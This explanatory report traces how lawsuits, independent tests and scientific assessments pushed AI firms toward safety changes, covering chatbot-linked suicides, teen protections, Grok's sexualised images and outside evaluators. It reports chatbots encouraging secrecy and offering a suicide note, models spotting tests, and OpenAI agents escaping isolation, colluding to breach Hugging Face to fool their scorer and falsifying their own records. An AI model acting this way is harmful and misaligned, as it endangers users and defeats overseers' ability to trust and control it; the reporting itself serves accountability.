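Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after growing attached to one of the company's chatbots. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. PolitiFact quotes chat logs from the Raine case in which ChatGPT called itself Adam's friend, urged him not to leave something in view that might have alerted his family, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

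| Date | Evidence or pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI describes new protections for minors, some already in place |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A judge refuses to dismiss Garcia's case | |
| August 2025 | *Fake Friend*, then the Raine lawsuit | OpenAI promises parental controls and launches them in September |
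| September–October 2025 | Federal regulators demand information, and senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to AI companies | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages in January |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

*Fake Friend* criticised ChatGPT's lack of parental controls three weeks before the Raines sued OpenAI, so the company's new controls could be a response to either or both. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a long post admitting that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and saying that parental controls were coming. It had promised nothing so specific in reply to *Fake Friend*. OpenAI must have prepared some of this before the lawsuit, but the lawsuit still looks like the stronger influence.

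Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its decision about under-18s. Senators had introduced their bill the day before. Outside tests probably contributed to the news reports. In September, two child-safety groups had published 669 harmful interactions from 50 hours of conversations on accounts registered to children.

The May ruling let Garcia pursue a claim that the app was a defective product, which gave every chatbot company reason to think it was more likely to lose in court than before. In January 2026 Garcia became the first person to settle such a case, according to Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Google, which had a licensing deal with Character.AI, joined in settling several families' lawsuits.

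### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

A settlement leaves this question open because no court rules on it. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replies that the chatbot also gave instructions, and both descriptions of the logs could be accurate.

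The Wall Street Journal linked GPT-4o to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Digital Trends cautions that these associations don't establish that chatbot use caused each incident. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 would do so annually even if the chatbot had no effect. Someone's use of ChatGPT before dying is therefore very weak evidence that it contributed to the death, and the lawsuits depend on what ChatGPT wrote to these users.

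The same arithmetic doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe. If it raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year. Nobody could detect a change that small, in either direction, by counting news stories. OpenAI is in a much better position than outsiders to study ChatGPT's effect on suicide risk, because it has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

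### What has improved, and who measured it

The evidence that ChatGPT became safer after GPT-4o comes partly from OpenAI and partly from outsiders.

| Measured by | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree with users too readily, than its predecessor |
| OpenAI | In long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed safety policy in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model |
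| City University of New York and King's College London | GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o |
| Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence |

The independent results support the direction of OpenAI's claims but not the 99% figure, which measures how well its models follow the company's own rules.

In the most ambitious of the outside tests, a 2026 study, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised templates of what users write, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Axios. The templates made the simulations more realistic than prompts an outsider invents, but also gave two of the tested companies some say over the material.

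Chatbots had become less likely to reinforce delusions and almost never urged users to harm themselves. They did much worse when the danger was indirect, and many would still write a farewell letter or help with a practical preparation. Some of these answers also included a helpline number, so a company that counts helpline referrals would record them as successes.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates products for families, found in November that chatbots often handled short exchanges about mental health well but did much worse as the conversation continued. The finding is relevant to the case of Adam Raine, who had talked to ChatGPT for months.

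### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's testers had just finished a round of tests on teenagers' accounts, so they repeated the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all, after the launch. The earlier round gave them a baseline for comparison, which most audits of AI products lack.

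Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports how often the chatbot gave one to a 13-year-old's account:

| Response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
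| Involved a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six responses and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, mostly on topics such as depression, where they dropped from 63% to 3%, but they rose from 4% to 58% on drug and alcohol use. The chatbot refused sexual roleplay throughout, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound. The testers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and they didn't measure how often their scorers agreed.

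The most disputed finding concerns alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. The main tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. The testers suspect that the system responds more to a long history of worrying messages than to a single emergency.

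OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. A spokesperson said most of the testing might have begun and ended before parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. The testers replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, and stood by their conclusion.

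OpenAI's objection is valid for any account linked for less than three hours, but the testers have not said how many accounts that was. The objection doesn't explain the missing referrals, because referrals don't depend on a parent's account. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing a draft of the report, so until then a parent could have linked an account and assumed it was working immediately.

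The testers have interests of their own. Common Sense Media campaigns for laws on children's use of AI, and its testing institute takes money from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. The campaigning could encourage harsh ratings and the funding lenient ones. Despite the funding, the institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk."

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named after Adam Raine. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill and OpenAI endorsed it. The two had promoted rival ballot measures before they joined forces in January. A company that expects voters to impose a rule has reason to help write it, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that a test or a lawsuit persuaded the company.

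The law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the main duties. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must assess a product's risks before releasing it, refer children in crisis to help, and by default limit a child to two hours a day. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, as the Raines say ChatGPT did with their son.

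Most of these duties begin in July 2027. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent failure affecting 100,000 children could cost $500 million. Children who suffer serious harm, or their parents, can also sue. California's earlier chatbot law, in force since January 2026, let injured people sue, but its special protections for children applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor. Adam's Law replaces those protections with a longer list of duties, so families can point to more specific failures.

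The law also requires each operator to get an independent child-safety audit by January 2029 and another every two years, and to publish a summary. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, no other state had required such audits. But because the operator arranges the audit, the auditor is less of an outsider than Common Sense Media was.

### Lawsuits that don't depend on a local death

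Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The suits came a week after the test of ChatGPT for Teens appeared, but states take months to prepare such cases, so the test can't have prompted them. Attorneys general were already pressing AI companies in December 2025, when a letter from 42 of them cited at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

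Oregon followed on 17 November, asking for at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told reporters that no specific incident in the state had led him to sue, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). His press release, *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026), instead refers to "multiple studies" and to deaths elsewhere. The complaint uses Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT for Teens offered no resource in about a quarter of the cases that warranted one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

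Oregon's consumer-protection claim shows most clearly what tests have added to the families' lawsuits. A family that sues over a death has to show that the chatbot helped cause it, which is very hard. Under its consumer-protection law, Oregon can argue that OpenAI told parents the product was safe when it wasn't. A test with invented teenagers is direct evidence for that claim because it shows whether the product did what the company promised. Oregon is also suing for negligence, and for that claim it will still have to show causation.

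Each additional lawsuit also raises OpenAI's chance of losing at least one. If it had a 20% chance of losing each of nine independent state lawsuits, that chance would be 87% ($1 - 0.8^9$). The real chance is lower because the states rely on similar evidence, so a weakness in one case may also undermine the others. OpenAI's managers can also look to Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay as much as $18 billion over ten years to settle claims that it had designed its social networks to addict children, according to The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*.

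The group behind *Fake Friend* says its research is helping Oregon's case. It published a new test on 23 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks. The drop from the earlier 53% doesn't show that ChatGPT has improved, because the earlier figure came from the API and the new test examined promises that OpenAI had made since.

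### When a safer chatbot upsets its users

Sudden changes to a chatbot can themselves hurt people who depend on it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. The first came in February 2023, when Replika, a companion app, removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data-protection authority raised concerns about children. The second came in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less flattering than its predecessor and, to many users, colder.

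After the updates, negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*. Many users wrote as if someone had died or left them. Among posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. The study measured language, not illness, and people who post on these forums are probably more attached to the chatbots than most users. It doesn't show that the updates did more harm than good. But the Italian regulator had acted to protect children, and many of the upset users were adults in other countries.

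Such users also have leverage. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying customers within days of complaints about GPT-5, and didn't retire GPT-4o until February 2026. By the following October, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a chatbot's warmth, but this is hard to reconcile with those lawsuits, which allege that warmth is part of the defect. Giving users notice and phasing the change in seems more workable.

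Character.AI's safety changes made its characters less compelling, and users were leaving, according to reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational problems. It had once been worth $1 billion, and RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) puts its assets at between $50 million and $100 million. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from the lawsuits, the safeguards or competition. Meanwhile, small developers have been building companion chatbots with fewer protections, so some of the harm may move to their products.

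### Abuse images and the data behind them

Outsiders can't test an image generator for child abuse material the way they tested ChatGPT, because producing such an image is a crime in many countries, even for a researcher. The evidence comes mainly from a few organisations legally allowed to handle such material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Most of those were realistic enough to be treated as photographs under that law. In 2025 the charity found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before. Changes in where its analysts looked may explain some of that rise, but hardly all of it.

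Offenders mostly used software that anyone could download, such as Stable Diffusion, so campaigners had no single company to press. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory traced part of the problem to LAION-5B, a German non-profit's dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel compared the images behind suspicious links with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so he didn't have to look at them, and a Canadian child-protection centre checked the matches. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

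That is about one entry in 1.8 million. Thiel wrote that these images need not have had a drastic effect on what the models produced, since a model can combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Keeping them was still indefensible, and LAION withdrew the dataset as the report came out. It released a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed. At about the same time, the company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Thiel had said developers should stop distributing where safeguards were missing. Other people had already copied the model, and those copies remain in use.

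In this case, the evidence led to a fix without a court's involvement. LAION acted at once, the change matched the finding, and making it was a small burden compared with keeping illegal material. However, the fix could not change models that people had already downloaded.

Four months after Thiel's report, the child-safety charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced a pledge by AI companies to keep abuse material out of their training data, test their models for the ability to produce it, and maintain those protections after release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed it, along with the smaller companies Civitai and Metaphysic. xAI and the image company Midjourney did not sign.

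### The Grok images

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it also replies publicly to users on X, the social network xAI bought in 2025. Just before the new year, X made it easy for anyone to have Grok alter a photograph someone else had posted. Many users asked it to show women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or wearing less.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence or pressure | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Reuters counts 102 such requests in ten minutes, and India gives X 72 hours to act | |
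| 9 January | British ministers threaten action | On X, only paying subscribers can ask Grok for images |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
| 22 January | Two estimates of the total appear | |
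| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings | |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate produced one of the two estimates. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days, and used software to help sort them. About 65% of the sample were sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million in total. About 100 were sexualised pictures of apparent children, which implies some 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few of these, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

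The group's definition included people in swimwear. The group didn't examine the original photographs or the requests, so it couldn't say how many images showed real people who hadn't consented. The New York Times used a narrower category and estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The true scale of the abuse is uncertain, but both estimates exceed a million images.

Outsiders could produce these figures because Grok posted the images publicly. This gave them a real total to measure against, which nobody outside OpenAI has for ChatGPT conversations. The figures leave out images that users made privately in Grok's own app.

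The estimates can't explain what xAI changed, since they appeared eight days after the second restriction. Screenshots, complaints from victims, small counts by journalists, and threats from governments came first. Earlier evidence without government threats had achieved little. In August 2025 a reporter showed that Grok's video tool would undress Taylor Swift without being asked to, and campaigners called for an investigation, but xAI kept the tool's "spicy" setting. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, and the investigation in Britain, are the best explanation for the January restrictions.

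The totals may matter more in court, where penalties can depend on the number of violations. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images of children made with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says Virginia is using the group's research.

Journalists also found the restrictions were incomplete. Later in January, nine Reuters reporters privately uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 when the reporters tried again about two weeks later. Grok's public account on X, where outsiders could count the images, had largely stopped producing them.

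### Signers and non-signers of the Thorn pledge

Reuters gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same requests, and all three refused. Their makers had signed the Thorn pledge and xAI had not, so signing the pledge seems at first to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

The distinction is less clear in other cases. Weeks earlier, WIRED had found people swapping instructions for getting ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. In WIRED's own limited tests, simple requests worked. The pledge concerned children and these women were adults, but both cases involve the same tools and safeguards. Midjourney, which didn't sign, has long banned sexual images of any kind.

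Civitai, which did sign the pledge, hosts image models that its users build and share. In May 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, most of them on Civitai. About 96% of those people were women, and many of the models were meant for making sexual images. Civitai banned models of real people that month, more than a year after signing the pledge. The ban came after the companies that processed its card payments, which could cut off its income within days, had demanded stricter rules.

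## Scientific assessments and independent testing of frontier models

A company can dismiss a campaign group's test as biased or badly designed, but it is harder to dismiss a conclusion that many scientists have reviewed together, especially if some of them work for the company. A shared assessment takes away some of the excuses for doing nothing, though it doesn't force anyone to act. The best-documented example concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans.

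### DuPont and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis in *Nature*. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

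$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone and the second releases the chlorine, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told Congress that year that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975. The promise was easy to make because nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone and DuPont didn't say who would judge the evidence. Estimates of the eventual loss also kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at 16.5% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984.

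In May 1985, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, and some scientists blamed winds or the solar cycle instead of CFCs. In September 1986, DuPont came out in favour of international limits. A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The first strong direct evidence that chlorine was responsible came about two weeks later, when scientists announced the results of research flights into the ozone hole.

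On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop producing CFCs, arguing that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, reported that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969, after allowing for natural changes. This was the first authoritative finding of ozone loss over the regions where most people live. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. One of its scientists had worked with the panel, so it would have been hard for the company to dismiss the panel as hostile or uninformed.

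### Why DuPont changed its mind

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported regulation partly because it hoped to profit from substitutes. Suppose a CFC sells for $1.50 a kilogram and a substitute costs $4 to make, so nobody will buy the substitute. If a treaty then cuts the supply of CFCs and their price rises to $5, a company that can make the substitute can sell it at a profit. But the limit has to apply to its rivals too, or they will keep selling CFCs at $1.50. DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, which brought in about 2% of its revenue.

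DuPont's hope of selling substitutes explains its support for limits in 1986 better than it explains the phase-out. The treaty had already improved the market for substitutes by September 1987, yet Heckert refused to stop production six months later. The panel's report was the main change between his refusal and the company's reversal. The Senate also approved the treaty on 14 March, by 83 votes to 0, but that only committed the United States to cuts DuPont already supported.

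So the science probably determined when DuPont gave up CFCs, while regulation and substitutes made giving them up affordable. The old promise also mattered, because without it DuPont could have accepted the panel's findings and gone on selling as much as the treaty allowed.

The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out, because its members had to stop importing CFCs from them. The voluntary AI pledges contain nothing comparable. Like DuPont, AI developers have made conditional promises, in their case to pause if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, though several have since weakened them. But no outside body can yet measure whether a model has become that dangerous in the way the panel could measure ozone.

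### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest AI equivalent to the ozone assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

A writing team drafts each chapter of the International AI Safety Report from existing research. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then comment on the drafts, along with reviewers from companies and civil society. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers have the final say over the text. Governments have less control than they do over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. The report doesn't recommend policies.

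The 2026 edition separates what the evidence supports from what remains open:

| Subject | Well supported | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Models can supply expert-level information relevant to such weapons | How much they would help a novice in practice |
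| Safety tests | Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and results don't reliably predict behaviour in use | How large the gap is for a given model |
| Loss of control | Models are getting better at working without supervision | Whether and when they could escape human control |

After this assessment, a developer can't plausibly claim that passing a few tests proves its model safe. It can still claim that its model wouldn't help a novice build a weapon, because the assessment left that question open. Although outsiders wrote the assessment, some of its most important evidence came from developers. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice, and outsiders know about those tests mainly because the developers described them.

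The 2026 report also has less political backing than the first. *TIME* reported that the United States, home to most frontier developers, declined to support the new edition.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

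The panel's main job is to summarize existing research each year in a way that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly scheduled the first summary for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel covers benefits as well as risks but leaves out military uses, and it can't demand data from companies. Bengio is also a member, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no one in common.

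### Tests that depend on access

Other outsiders test the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It found ways round the safeguards of every system it examined, although the work was getting harder. The time its experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

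Private tests can change a product quickly. In 2025 the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an attacker could combine two flaws in ChatGPT Agent to take control of a user's session. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. Because the fix was so quick and addressed exactly what the center had found, there is little doubt that the test prompted it. But the public knows about the fix because OpenAI chose to describe it, and companies have less reason to publicise findings they ignored.

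Anyone can buy access to a model after its release, but outsiders who want to test it earlier need the developer to give them access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to outside testers, including the two government institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

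The terms of such tests can be restrictive. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over the internet before its release in September. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they monitored those models. METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

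| Assessor | Main funding | What it needs from developers | Control over what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | Nothing, though it uses what they publish | The chair and writers |
| UN panel | The UN and its members | Nothing, though it uses what they publish | The panel |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Voluntary access before release | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
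| METR | Donors | Voluntary access, sometimes with free computing | METR, subject to the developer's redactions or edits |

Evaluators with more access therefore tend to be less independent. The two panels can write what they like but can't see inside a company, while the testers see more but must ask the company for access again next time. The British government has also signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to promote the use of their products, which further complicates its institute's position.

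### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate and then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 29–31 July | Three outside investigators first work at OpenAI |
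| 5–6 and 15–16 August | The investigators return for more data |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 26 August | The investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports |

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both non-profits), published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It came out eight days after OpenAI announced the pause, so its publication can't have caused the pause.

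OpenAI knew some of the findings earlier because the investigators had given it two private reports by mid-August, but the breach better explains the pause. OpenAI had known for four weeks that its agents were probably responsible, was running its own investigation and had kept its planned fixes outside the investigators' remit. If outside evidence influenced the pause, it was more likely the victim's disclosure on 16 July.

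The report had a clearer effect on the public account of what happened. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved.

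The investigators also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of their tasks were impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. In July, The Decoder had reported, citing OpenAI, that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. If that had been their only aim, OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by guarding the solutions better, but that would not stop agents from trying to deceive whatever is grading them.

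The investigation also changed what OpenAI disclosed. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller records. They eventually analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning.

Six days on site was very little time for so much material, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read most of it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted.

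METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In a footnote, the investigators said they worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admitted that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission for their next investigation are not fully independent of it, even if it doesn't pay them.

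It is harder to say whether the report affected anyone with power over OpenAI. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He could have learned of the breach from OpenAI or Hugging Face, so the lawsuit is weak evidence of the report's influence.

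### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September, seventeen days after the report, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. The investigation had shown that such work was possible, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach, because it arose earlier in development. But the report was at most one of several reasons for the promises, since METR had already called for independent investigations in July and researchers were resigning over safety.

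On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies had been running a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected to this kind of commercial tie in an open letter, and Accenture barely counts as an outsider under the definition used here.

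The negotiations over publication were harder. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Both companies disputed this to some extent. Anthropic said the article didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

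METR got better terms from Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions to protect such things as customer data and details of how the models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

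Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't remove its examiners. Withdrawing access after such a public promise would be embarrassing, however.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Three weeks later METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who explained that the work on the reports had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it.

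METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate deserves much less weight than the benchmark scores, since experienced programmers in a 2025 METR experiment thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

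Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's interest in keeping the details from its competitors.

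The second report comes closest to what the ozone panel did. In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would report on where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

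Anthropic would now find it very hard to deny that AI is accelerating its research. It can still dispute whether the threshold has been crossed, because METR called this plausible but didn't claim to have shown it. DuPont could similarly dispute the evidence more easily before March 1988 than after.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

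| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
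| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate | Six weeks from early December, with no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

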